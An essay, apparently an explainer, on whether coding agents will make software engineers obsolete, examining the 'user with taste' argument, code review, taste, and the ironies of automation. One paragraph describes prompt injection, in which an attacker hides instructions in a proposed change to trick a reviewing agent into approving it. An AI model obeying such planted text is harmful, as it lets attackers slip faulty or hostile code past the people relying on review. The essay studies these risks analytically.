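# Will coding agents make software engineers obsolete? The "user with taste" model of software work

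## Coding agents and what "obsolete" could mean

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects computer code over many steps with little human input. In 2024 such systems were a curiosity. By the end of 2026 they write much of the software that people used to write, and software engineers disagree about what work will be left for them. One forecast is that developers will stop reading code as well as writing it, and will instead describe what they want, try the result, and accept it or send it back, as a customer with good taste would. Other engineers think this is a mistake, because some of the worst faults in software aren't visible to users until they are expensive to fix.

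The word "obsolete" conflates several of these disagreements. Separating them requires some knowledge of how a software team works and what the tools can now do.

### One feature request, start to finish

Suppose a medical clinic's patients can book appointments on its website but have to phone to reschedule. The clinic's manager asks the software team for a button that lets patients reschedule online.

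The *request* is usually vaguer than it looks. It may leave out how late a patient can move an appointment, or whether the doctor gets a message. Somebody has to ask and then write the answers down, typically as an "issue", an entry in the team's shared list of work. The next step is *design*, which means deciding which parts of the existing program will change, where the new information will be stored, and what should happen when two patients try to book the same slot at the same time. *Coding* turns the design into instructions that a computer can run. The engineer works on a branch, a separate copy of the repository (the store that holds the code and its whole history), so that half-finished work can't break the live site. The code and its internal design make up the implementation, as opposed to what the software does for its users.

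*Tests* are small programs that run the new code and compare what happens with what should happen. For example, a test might move an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, then check that the Tuesday slot is free again. *The Factory Model* (2026), an essay on software engineer Addy Osmani's website, recommends writing the tests first, watching them fail, and only then writing code until they pass. A test written after the code will probably check what the code happens to do rather than what it should do.

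In *code review*, a person or a program reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. The engineer submits the change as a "pull request", a colleague comments on it, and once the colleague is satisfied, one of them merges it into the main copy. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of coding models based on what the people in charge of real projects look for during review. The criteria include correctness, the quality of the tests, whether the change stays within its scope, its style, and whether it fits the standards of the rest of the code. A reviewer at the clinic might therefore find that the button works but still refuse the change because the engineer copied the rule about opening hours instead of reusing the existing one, and somebody could later change one copy and forget the other.

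*Release* makes the new version available to patients while somebody watches for errors. *Maintenance* is all the work after that, often for years: fixing bugs, closing security holes, keeping up with changes in other people's software, and adding the next feature.

Coding has only ever been part of the cost of software. Paul Ford, who used to run a software services firm, gave an example in a New York Times piece that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. Converting a large, awkward data set would have cost a client $350,000 at full 2021 prices. That would have covered a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months of design, coding and testing, plus maintenance. Ford recently did the job himself in his spare time, as a favour to a friend, using a coding agent on a $200-a-month plan.

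### From finishing lines to working overnight

GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, completed lines of code. A programmer typed the start of a statement, the tool suggested the rest, and the programmer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. This saved keystrokes, but programmers still had to write code, run it, find the mistakes and repeat.

Chat came next, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A programmer could describe a function in plain English, paste the answer into the program, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. Editors such as Cursor later let the model read the project and change files directly, so programmers no longer had to copy text back and forth, but they still started each step and looked at each result.

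An agent goes through that loop without the person. A surrounding program, which developers call a harness, lets the model open files, change them, run commands and read the output. *Agentic Programming* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's website, describes a workflow in which the programmer types a request, often with saved guidelines attached. The model then edits the files, runs the code, checks the test results and carries on, sometimes for hours. *The future of agentic coding* (2026), also on Osmani's site, describes GitHub's version. Somebody assigns an issue to the agent, which sets up a temporary cloud environment, copies the repository, makes a branch, writes the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. If the reviewer comments that a test is missing, the agent revises the pull request. At the clinic, the agent would take over everything between the issue and the review.

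Long jobs were a problem at first, partly because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and a long session fills it up. One remedy is compaction, in which an agent nearing the limit replaces the session's history with a summary of the important parts, then continues. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, was the company's first model trained to do this, though Willison points out that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was already summarising its sessions.

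Agents' test scores also rose sharply in under two years. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Devin, an early agent from Cognition, raised the record on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, from 1.96% to 13.86% in 2024. It adds that agents in 2025 routinely completed more than 80% of the same tasks. That is a little generous, since the best score Willison recorded in mid-November 2025 was 77.9%, on a filtered subset of the tasks.

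Many developers nonetheless remember a sudden improvement rather than a gradual one, and they date it to the last weeks of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, and LeadDev reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of it. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, a sceptic, tried to break the new models with jobs that would have taken him months, but they kept getting the jobs right. The programmer Adam Tornhill wrote his last line of code by hand at about this time, after almost four decades, and only realised it later. *November Inflection* (2026), another entry on Fowler's site, adds the Christmas holidays as a cause, because they gave people who had been too busy to play with the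 new models a couple of weeks off.

These are impressions, and other people's enthusiasm may have influenced them. But they could be accurate without a sudden leap in the underlying technology. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026), the length of software task that models could manage had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Willison's explanation is that the models got somewhat better, as they had before, but this time the improvement was enough to make many harder problems possible. That seems plausible, because a small improvement in skill at each step can take an agent from going wrong in most long jobs to going wrong in only a few, so that it no longer needs constant watching.

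As of December 2026, an agent can take a written description of a substantial feature and return a working version a day later. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, by a rough estimate that Cotra reports, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled human that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) describes the abilities of public models that matter for AI research as still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Large groups of agents can do more. One developer, Jarred Sumner, directed them in rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language. The agents produced over a million lines of code in 11 days, using about $165,000 worth of computing, and after a couple of months of refinement the result runs on millions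 of developers' machines. They could check the new version against the old one, which helps a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Agents are still bad at guessing what the user meant, respecting constraints that nobody stated, and foreseeing the long-term consequences of a change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) singles out these weaknesses, and the best model in its October results scored 45.5%.

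### Author, reviewer, user

A person can have one of three roles in relation to a piece of code. The author writes it, perhaps with a tool that completes lines. The reviewer lets an agent write it, reads the result before accepting it, and is responsible for how it works internally. The user judges software by outcome, accepting it based on its behaviour, tests and measurements without reading the code. *Agentic Programming* makes nearly the same distinctions. It uses "agentic programming" only for the reviewer's way of working, and "vibe coding" for when people forget that the code exists.

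In the clinic example, the author writes the rescheduling code. The reviewer reads the agent's pull request and notices that it adds a second copy of the opening-hours rule. The user books a fake appointment, moves it, tries the same thing on a phone, and checks the error rate after release, but never learns about the second copy.

Paul Dix (2026), in *The end of programming*, states the user's position plainly: agents will write most new software, and people will review only the end result. Dix, who founded the database company InfluxData, tried this on its database. Anthropic's Fable model worked for 14 hours on one new feature and 28 hours on another. Both worked after the agent did some more testing and fixing, though Dix says neither is ready for customers. Unlike a customer, he laid out the architecture of both features himself and, for the second, worked through a design with the model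 before it started. In a July 2026 post collected in emschwartz.me's *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, the programmer antirez similarly argues that looking at the code is often pointless if you control the ideas in your software. Both men have stopped reading the code, or would like to, but they know a great deal about what it would contain. The clinic's manager could hold the same position without knowing any of this. *The Factory Model* reports that people who have never written a line of code are already launching software.

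Which position applies depends more on the particular change than on the person making it, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Willison vibe coded a toy app for his own slides the night before a talk. In May 2026, in another post in the emschwartz.me collection, he admitted that he had also stopped reviewing every line his agents wrote for production software, and that he felt guilty about it. *Coding is solved* (Lenny Rachitsky, 2026) reports that by November Willison thought the job had changed more in a year than in the rest of his 27-year career.

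### Five meanings of "obsolete"

Somebody who says that software engineers are becoming obsolete could mean any of the following.

| Meaning | What it claims | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Typing | People no longer write code by hand | The share of new code that agents write |
| 2. Reading | People no longer read the code that agents write | The share of changes that teams accept with no human reader |
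| 3. Employment | Fewer people work as software engineers | Headcounts |
| 4. Pay | The skill no longer earns a premium | Wages compared with those of similarly educated workers |
| 5. Merger | The work survives inside other jobs, and the separate occupation disappears | Job titles and duties |

Much of the public argument comes from people using different rows of the table. Dix's "end of programming" is about typing and reading code. *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), an essay on seldo.com, assumes that agents will take over every step from coding to running the finished system. It still expects plenty of work for developers because it also assumes that the world's need for software has no upper limit. Someone who accepts the first assumption but rejects the second could conclude that the profession is doomed.

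In February 2026, engineers at major technology companies told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, that they had stopped writing code. They were still employed as engineers and otherwise worked much as before. An engineer who reviews code instead of writing it still reads as much code as before, or more.

People can't stop reading code entirely while they still type it, since anyone who types a line has read it. But they can stop reading it without any effect on jobs, pay or the occupation. Software for one's own use is the clearest case, and Willison's slide app put nobody out of work. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Alex Ewerlöf (2026) rejects the idea that engineering is now about taste, but even he accepts that nobody needs to read the code of personal software. He says the same of a proof of concept and, sourly, of a cyberattack, where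 the risk falls on somebody else.

Employment can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with agents. Large technology companies laid off thousands of people, including engineers, in late 2022 and 2023, after interest rates rose and the pandemic boom faded but before the coding agent Devin appeared. The engineers who stayed still typed code and read each other's, and their jobs kept the same titles and paid well. Total employment can also hide differences between groups. *We are all Product Engineers now* describes a market that has collapsed for junior programmers while growing for senior ones.

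Programmers' pay could fall even if their skill stayed as useful as ever. If a country trained so many programmers that the skill was no longer scarce, their wages could sink to those of other office workers, though every one of them might still have a job writing code and reviewing colleagues' work.

Software engineering could also merge into other jobs without any decline in coding. A biologist who writes her own analysis programs types and reads code, and may well earn more for being able to, but her employer counts her as a biologist. If all programming moved into jobs like hers, software engineers would disappear from the statistics even if as many people programmed as before. Some engineers already feel pressure to take on work from other jobs. Ivan Turkovic, in a February 2026 post excerpted on emschwartz.me, complains that companies now expect a mid-level engineer who used to look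 after servers and databases to understand product strategy, deployment and security as well, without extra pay or time. *We are all Product Engineers now* is more cheerful about this change. It predicts that the remaining job will be working out what people want, with the title "product engineer" and a salary of $240,000.

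## The argument that developers become users with taste

People who expect developers to stop reading code tend to give their reasons separately, but together the reasons form an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Coding agents implement software at least as well as most engineers do.
2. A person who reads an agent's code therefore finds too little wrong with it to repay the time.
3. The software's behaviour, together with tests and measurements, is enough to decide whether to accept it.
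4. What to build still depends on what people want.
5. So people keep the work of giving direction and judging results, and agents do the rest.

The person in step 5 is a user with taste. No one has established who coined the phrase, and the people who might accept it as a label hold rather different versions of the argument.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. Researchers could give the same jobs to agents and engineers, measure what human reviewers catch and how long they take, and track software that teams accepted without reading the code. The answers will differ between kinds of software, so all three premises could be true of a booking page and false of a pacemaker. Premise 4 is partly about what "good software" means, since a program that nobody has a use for isn't good. But who is best at finding out what people want is another empirical question.

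Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Teams review even good engineers' code, so an agent that only matched a good engineer would still need someone to review its code. The missing step is that other checks, including review by other agents, have already caught most of what a person would catch.

Even then, the answer depends on what the remaining faults cost. Suppose that a fraction *p* of changes still contain a serious fault after all the automatic checks, that a human reader notices such a fault with probability *d*, and that a missed one costs *L*. Reading a change then saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, and it pays if that is more than the cost of the reading. To take some invented numbers, say that a reading costs $50, one change in 200 has a serious fault, and the reader notices one fault in four. Reading pays if the average fault costs more than $40,000. The clinic's rescheduling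 button is probably below that, unless it exposes patients' records, and a bank's payment system is far above it. Better agents lower *p*, which raises the threshold, but *p* would have to become extremely small before it made sense to stop reading code that could kill somebody. (The sum also leaves out anything the reader learns by reading.)

### Builders and product engineers

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, has argued for something like this throughout 2026. He discussed what comes after coding is "solved" in *Head of Claude Code*, a podcast interview with Lenny's Newsletter. In June he told Fortune (2026) that he hadn't written a line of code by hand for about eight months, and that Claude Code now writes all of its own code. He told Platformer, a technology newsletter, that the title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of the year and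 give way to something like "builder", because the designers and managers around him were shipping code too.

Cherny also predicted that there would be 100 times as many engineers as there are today. That figure depends on a generous definition of "engineer" that includes everybody who writes code or uses agents to write it. The clinic's manager would count as an engineer after asking an agent for a rescheduling button. His forecast about hiring is more modest. He expects that companies may want fewer engineers of the present kind but will hire more builders.

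His claim that coding is solved is also narrower than the slogan. According to LeadDev's *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026), he was talking about the kind of work he does himself. By August, he was telling start-up founders at an event that coding was close to solved for most development tasks, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026). He expects builders to differ in how well they ask questions, design products, understand users and judge business value.

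He also explained how to hand over a job without reading the code. The builder states the goal, the constraints and what counts as finished, then gives the agent ways to check its own work, such as tests and screenshots. Anthropic already runs 20 to 30 routines every day in which agents delete dead code, add missing tests and merge duplicated pieces. So if an agent at the clinic made a second copy of the opening-hours rule, another agent might remove it that night without anyone having read either change.

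Anthropic sells tools for this way of working, which is a reason for some caution. Cherny's experience may also be a poor guide to other people's, because he uses the tool he builds. He finds out quickly when it goes wrong, whereas someone building payroll software for strangers may not.

LeadDev asked two people in the software industry about the word "builder". Drew DeVault, who calls himself a software engineer, found it "pretty obnoxious". He thinks engineering means understanding a system and fitting a solution within its constraints, and that a machine left to do this will make a mess of it, so he rejects premise 1. Katie Wokasch, head of product engineering at name.com, likes that people with no technical background can now build things. Much like Cherny, she expects engineers to spend less time on syntax and more on judgement. But her engineers still review the output and make sure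 that a promising prototype keeps working when real customers use it. If she's right, trying out the prototype isn't enough, and premise 3 fails.

LeadDev also reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, has divided company jobs into builders, sellers and "measurers". He thinks measurers, who do work such as oversight and compliance, are the most exposed to automation. Someone who spends the day inspecting finished software and approving or rejecting it seems to measure at least as much as they build.

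Laurie Voss, a co-founder of npm (a service JavaScript programmers use to share code), reaches a similar position by elimination. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, he sorts the tasks of making software by how soon he thinks agents will take them over. He says agents have already taken over writing code and will take over review and maintenance next, followed by releasing software and scaling it to more users. The tasks he calls "possibly safe" are deciding what to build, deciding what counts as good, and making the result a pleasure to use, though he is least sure about the last.

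Voss doesn't think that premises 1 to 3 are all true yet. He rates current agents as very good at writing code and mediocre at everything after it, and assumes that this is temporary. When he spoke to Conor Bronsdon (2026) in *AI Codes*, he still saw a need for human code review, experience of running systems, and tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully write down. He also had no settled answer on how junior engineers will acquire judgement, though apprenticeships might help.

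In *Code you didn't write*, Jared Palmer, vice president of engineering at Cognition, argues that slow development used to limit bad taste, and that the taste that matters most now is knowing what to ask for before any code exists. Suppose the clinic's manager wanted every patient to fill in a ten-question survey before rescheduling. In 2021 the team would have needed weeks to build it, during which somebody might have objected or the money might have run out. An agent can build it in a morning. If Palmer is right, "user" is a slightly misleading word for what developers are becoming, because a user mostly reacts to finished things. Someone who can judge results but doesn't know what to ask for would end up rejecting a lot of competently made software.

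### The case against human review

Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, gives the fullest defence of premise 2. In *The End of Code Review*, he argues that agents can do everything that human review is for, more cheaply and at any hour. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working time on review, and the author of a change often waits more than a day for comments. Teams also get less from review than they think. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly raised style, small improvements and questions about intent. Another group at Microsoft concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not the deep ones.

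Monperrus is especially critical of requiring a person to approve the code an agent writes. Agents produce hundreds of plausible, consistent lines in which a subtle error is hard to see, so the reviewer checks that the tests pass and approves the change. Agents also write faster than anyone can read, so unreviewed changes pile up and reviewers rush. Monperrus thinks this gives a team the delays of review without the protection. He would have an independent agent review each change, and bring in a person only when the agent is unsure or the change exceeds an agreed level of risk.

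Monperrus makes substantial exceptions, keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. He later adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Ewerlöf, who rejects the claim that coding is solved, says that most software companies pay engineers to write has a low tolerance for risk, citing examples such as finance, healthcare and aviation. This may not contradict Monperrus's view that agents can approve the vast majority of changes, because Ewerlöf is classifying industries while Monperrus is classifying changes, and even a bank makes many routine changes. Ewerlöf also says that the effort worth spending on understanding code depends on how many people a failure would reach, whether it would spread, and how soon somebody would notice. Each of these factors raises or lowers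 *L*.

Monperrus offers no new data, and some of his evidence supports the other side. The work that found reviews poor at catching deep bugs also found them valuable for spreading knowledge and making code easier to maintain. He proposes that agents write explanations and summaries instead, but somebody has to read those, and he argues against review partly because people have no time to read. He names four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. He claims that agents can serve all four but never argues separately for the last.

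He answers several objections himself, with mixed success. An agent may miss mistakes that its own model family tends to make, so he suggests using specialised security models as reviewers. Another objection is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a proposed change to trick the reviewing agent into approving it. In June, Monperrus wrote that nobody had a complete defence, but the problem now looks smaller. In August, Cherny said that Anthropic could hardly reproduce a working attack on its Opus 5 model. By late November, according to Rachitsky, Simon Willison thought that prompt injection might be solved, which he had once considered impossible.

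Monperrus's answer about architecture is weaker. A human reviewer may notice that a change duplicates something or will block a later extension. Monperrus replies that teams should protect the overall design through design documents and separate architecture reviews. But a design document records what the team intended, so a person or an agent still has to check whether the code follows it.

Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, suggests a compromise in which agents read the code and a second person reads their report, checks that the change was worth making, and makes sure it won't pull the project in the wrong direction. Paxton thinks it is increasingly a waste of time for a person to review every line. Yet the same post complains that machines write "sprawling, hideous amalgamations of code" that repeat the same calls. These views are consistent only if ugly code no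 longer causes much trouble, perhaps because agents will also maintain it.

### Three things people mean by taste

If premises 1 to 3 are true, now or soon, how much step 5 can reassure engineers depends on what "taste" is. Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, describes it as the technology industry's catch-all term for whatever AI leaves to people. In February 2026 Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that taste would matter more once anyone could make anything, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new core skill", but neither defined it in these remarks.

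People use "taste" in at least three senses. It can mean a person's own *preference*, as when the clinic's manager likes calendars that start on a Monday. It can also mean *predicting what others will value*, such as knowing that elderly patients would rather have a short list of times than a calendar. Among engineers it often means *technical judgement*, knowing which designs will fail, become costly or resist change. An engineer with this kind of taste stores the clinic's opening hours in one place. Sean Goedecke defines an engineer's taste as the engineering values they rank highest. Kowalski insists in *Developing Taste* that taste is a trained instinct which people mistake for preference, but both uses are common.

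If taste means preference, the argument works well but gives customers little reason to pay engineers. A person who commissions software for their own use, at their own risk, is the right judge of whether they like it. But everyone has preferences, and customers don't pay engineers to have them. Even the music producer Rick Rubin is paid for something closer to predicting what other people will like. Nguyen quotes him as saying that he has no technical ability and that people pay him for his confidence in his taste, but musicians presumably wouldn't pay for it if he liked records that nobody else did.

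Predicting what others will value is a scarce skill, but engineers have no special claim to it. Product managers, designers and shop owners do it too, and some do it better. These predictions also turn out right or wrong, since people either use the product or they don't, and AI companies are good at training models on anything with a score. Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar whom Nguyen interviewed, points out that models have already absorbed a lot of human taste from criticism and from people's ratings of their answers. Paxton is more doubtful, because current training relies on problems with clear objectives and he thinks most real problems don't have them. A product may take a year to fail, and then nobody is sure why. That probably slows the models' learning, though it makes learning hard for people too.

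Engineers have the best claim to technical judgement, but this creates a problem for the argument. If premise 3 is right that behaviour and tests are enough to accept software, technical judgement adds nothing when the software is accepted. If it does add something, premise 3 is false and somebody ought to look at the implementation. An engineer can still use technical judgement earlier, as Paul Dix did when he designed his database features. That's sensible, but few database users could do it.

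Much of the optimism about taste comes from switching between meanings of the word. It is easy to show that people will keep their preferences, but the conclusion that engineers will keep well-paid work depends on "taste" meaning technical judgement, or at least an unusual ability to predict.

### "Whatever AI can't do yet"

In *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, Philip Su (2026) says he thinks the whole idea is a mistake and compares it with the enthusiasm for "prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests to a model. Two years earlier, journalists had called prompt engineering the durable profession of the future, because engineers were typing more and more prompts and good prompts were hard to write. They were right that prompts would matter, but they didn't foresee that models would become able to handle badly worded ones. Cherny's August talk gives Su some support. Anthropic cut more than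 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for Opus 5, and in some tests the model did better without them.

One of Su's two objections is to how people use the word "taste". Many, he says, use it for whatever AI can't currently do. At first, AI can write code but can't design a good interface. Later, it can design the interface but can't identify which apps people want. Eventually taste means only knowing what prompt to type next, and an AI will lack it until it starts every project by itself. Other people use the word for a quality that only humans could ever have, but can't say what that quality is. Su has seen the same thing happen to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), with sceptics moving from chess to Go to art as AI managed each one.

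Voss's list comes close to this. He calls deciding what to build the most durable part of the job, partly because he hasn't seen anyone set an agent to do it, and he says much the same about deciding what counts as good. What people had tried by September 2026 is weak evidence of what agents will be able to do over the ten years Voss is forecasting. The objection is weaker against anyone who defines the term in advance, because a task such as predicting whether elderly patients will like a list of times stays the same whether or not a model can do it.

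Su's other objection takes taste to mean the ability to make products that the public loves. He grants that somebody with the taste of Steve Jobs will do better than ever, because AI removes the obstacles between an idea and its delivery. But he says that every product manager he has worked with who dressed like Jobs thought they were his equal, and none of them were. In his view, nearly everyone believes they have taste, but very few can show it. He asks whether the creators of Beanie Babies had it, and whether all the people who read books about Pixar have gone on to make films with wonderful stories. Su thinks that an ordinary person, or even one far above the average, probably doesn't have better taste than a model.

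He gives evidence for only half of that. Commercial hits are rare and hard to repeat, so he is right to distrust people's confidence in their own taste. That doesn't show that models pick winners any better, and finding out would take a direct comparison of the kind researchers have begun to make. His standard is also very high, since most working software doesn't need millions of people to love it. The clinic's booking system has to suit one clinic, and someone without Steve Jobs's taste may know that clinic very well.

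### Taste in a file

Phil Calçado, a software engineer who has worked with AI coding systems since 2023, agrees with Su that there is nothing mystical about taste. In *Every Trick in the Book* (2026), he argues that taste is a skill people learn by study and practice, and that engineers can put much of it into the instructions they write for their agents. His concern is technical judgement. Models have been able to draw on practically every notable programming book for years, but the books disagree about what makes software good, and the model has to choose which advice suits the program at hand.

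Without guidance, agents usually copy the patterns in the existing code. That's fine unless the team has spent years trying to get rid of those patterns. If agents find no pattern, they tend to write the simplest thing that works. Calçado's example is a program that needs to fetch something from the web. One line of code will do it, but that line may hang forever when the other server is slow, or let an attacker reach machines inside the company's network. The team may already have written a safe version that the agent missed because it was in another part of the repository. An instruction on where to find the safe version and when to use it fixes the problem for every later job.

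This seems right, and it is awkward for engineers who hope to make a living from their taste. Instructions are easy to copy, so an engineer who writes good ones supplies judgement to every agent that reads them, including agents working for people who have none. In 2024 Calçado's company helped a client build a review tool that could infer a team's conventions from the changes its engineers had accepted or rejected, so the engineers didn't have to write them down. *Judgment and creativity are all you need*, an essay by an engineer at the company Imprint, takes the idea further. Three engineers there moved nearly all of the company's services to automatic release in about three months, and spent most of that time on design and on reviewing the agents' work. The essay concludes that judgement is now the tightest constraint, but predicts that publishers will distribute vetted files of expert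 instructions for areas like security, which would supply the judgement and leave only creativity in short supply.

Calçado's advice conflicts somewhat with that of Cherny, who tells developers to delete their custom configuration every six months and restore only the instructions that address what the model keeps getting wrong. They may be talking about different kinds of instructions. General advice on how to program well probably does become outdated as models improve, but a note that the old billing code is being phased out will still be needed, because even a better model can't infer the team's plans if nobody has supplied them. Calçado himself expects his account to hold only until the next big advance in AI.

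Some taste may never get into a file. Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, describes making digital art by following what pleases him, and asks how he could encode something he can hardly put into words. A tool that learns from accepted and rejected work avoids part of this problem, since he would still have to make choices but wouldn't have to explain them.

Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, argues that people acquire taste by doing the work, failing, and discovering what they dislike. She says that people like Rubin and Jobs could get by without practising because they were choosing among exceptional practitioners, whereas a person who directs a language model has only "the averages" to work with and needs better taste than Jobs did. The claim about averages is too strong for code in late 2026. Calçado quotes an experienced engineer, Cindy Sridharan,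 who gave Claude her favourite books and the code of engineers she admires, and who says it now writes better code than she does almost every time. But Sridharan knew which engineers to admire, presumably because she had written a lot of code herself, so her example supports Lemmer-Webber on where taste comes from.

### What the baker wants

The best reply to Su is that an agent works for somebody, its principal, and however clever it is, it can't decide what the principal wants. This holds even if people don't have better taste than models.

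Voss illustrated this with a baker who asks for a way to keep track of orders. In *Software Engineering is Dead. Long Live Product Engineering*, Voss told Bronsdon (2026) that there are "ten thousand pieces of software that fit that sentence", and that only one is right for the bakery. All ten thousand could have excellent code and pass their tests. Even a model trained on every programming book would have no information about whether this baker lets regular customers pay at the end of the month.

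Part of that problem is only missing information, which a model could collect by putting forty questions to the baker and looking through last year's orders. It could then perhaps predict what she'll like better than she could herself. If that were the whole problem, Su would eventually be proved right. But sometimes the answer doesn't exist yet. The baker may not know whether she wants to accept orders at midnight until she has tried it for a week. At the clinic, patients want to move appointments at the last minute and doctors want a day's notice. Even if a model can forecast how each group will react to any rule, the decision about whose convenience comes first still belongs to the clinic, because the clinic has to live with the result.

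This makes premise 4 fairly secure, but it doesn't establish step 5, at least if "people" there means engineers. The baker has the right to choose, and she had it before there were agents. An engineer who once decided how late a patient could reschedule was using authority that the clinic had delegated, often without noticing. The reply alone therefore supports a continuing role for customers, but an engineering profession survives only if something keeps customers from dealing with the agent directly.

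Voss thinks users will pay somebody else to specify their software because they aren't interested in learning how to do it. A baker, for example, would rather make croissants. He compares the person they would hire to the systems analyst of the 1960s. That job could employ a lot of people, particularly if cheap code makes it worthwhile to build software for small trades that never had any. But an agent that interviews its user well would make specifying software much less of a chore. Bronsdon says that drawing out what users need is still much harder for agents, but he also recommends "grill-me", a set of instructions that gets an agent to question its user. Users can therefore weigh a product engineer's fee against an hour of answering an agent's questions, which will probably become quicker and more pleasant.

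Responsibility is a stronger reason to keep a professional involved. Ewerlöf argues that an AI can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a person must be accountable, and that nobody can take responsibility for something they don't understand. Monperrus also keeps a named human for regulated code. But if Ewerlöf is right, trying out the software isn't enough to sign off on it. The accountable engineer has to understand the implementation, which means giving up premise 3 for that software and going back to being a reviewer.

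The baker may also need an engineer to think of requirements that she wouldn't. She can tell whether the order screen suits her and send it back if it doesn't, but she may never think to ask whether last month's orders would survive a disk failure. Until the disk fails, a program that backs up the orders will look the same to her as one that doesn't.

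## Technical judgement that finished software does not show

A single question to the agent would reveal that the baker has no backups. Someone who has worked on a program for years also knows things that are harder to ask about, such as which parts could be adapted to a new purpose and which would only appear to work. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that this knowledge is the main thing programmers produce, and that the code and documents are by-products. He called it the "theory" of the program, and held that a person who has it can explain the work, justify it and answer questions about it, as well as do it.

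Naur's best example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular kind of computer. One team had written a good one, and another team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second team had the annotated code, the documentation, written discussions of the design, and a contract that entitled them to advice. But in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored what the compiler could already do, though the documentation discussed it at length. The original team spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that help. About ten years later, a member of the original team found that many miscellaneous additions had made the compiler's original structure useless, though it was still visible.

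The rejected patches might well have worked. Naur argues that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit. Suppose the clinic's program treats each appointment as a booking of one doctor's time, and the clinic now wants to offer exercise classes for ten patients. An engineer who knows how the program represents time would change that part of the design. Someone who doesn't might add ten imaginary doctors, and the booking page would still look fine, so anyone judging by outcome would accept either version.

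In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It can keep running for years, and its death becomes visible only when somebody needs a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, software that agents wrote and no person ever understood was never alive, unless an agent can hold a theory too.

Naur thought nobody could write down a programmer's theory of a program. To fit a new demand into an old program, a programmer has to notice that the two are alike, and Naur believed that no list of criteria could define that likeness, any more than it could for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge with the phrase "we know more than we can tell". In *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) asked four senior practitioners to rate the plausibility of a future in which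 a company's whole way of making software is in files that agents follow. Three gave it five out of five. The fourth, who leads AI engineering at a car company, gave it two and quoted Polanyi.

Naur's examples are out of date, though. Computers now learn to recognise faces and tunes from examples, without anyone supplying the criteria. So a model may be able to acquire a skill even if people can't state it as rules. His argument still holds only where information is missing, which was the baker's problem. For example, a conversation with the clinic's doctors about how they use their time may never have been recorded in the repository. Naur's evidence was also thin. He criticised the advocates of programming methods for not running controlled experiments, but his own case rested on two stories from industry.

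### Supervisors who stop practising

If engineers direct agents instead of writing code, they may also lose what they know. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants where operators had gone from running the process to watching a computer run it. Experienced operators made a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners kept overshooting the target. But skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a beginner again when they have to take over. The job is also hardest then, because operators take over only when something unusual has happened.

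Bainbridge said much the same about knowledge, which people develop by using it and seeing whether it works. She worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were "riding on their skills" from the days of manual control, which later generations wouldn't have. Paul Dix and antirez are in that first generation. Both learned what good code looks like by writing it, and someone who starts work in 2027 may not get the chance. (Researchers have begun to test the effect of AI on programmers' learning in randomised trials.)

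Part of Bainbridge's argument supports the people who want to end human review. She cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. She also argued that a company sets "an impossible task" when it installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then has the operator check those decisions. Reviewing hundreds of changes made by agents, nearly all of them fine, is a similar job. Her remedies were regular practice at the controls or on a simulator, and she thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training because they gave people so little practice. A software team could similarly write an occasional feature by hand, but it would have to justify the cost every month that nothing went wrong.

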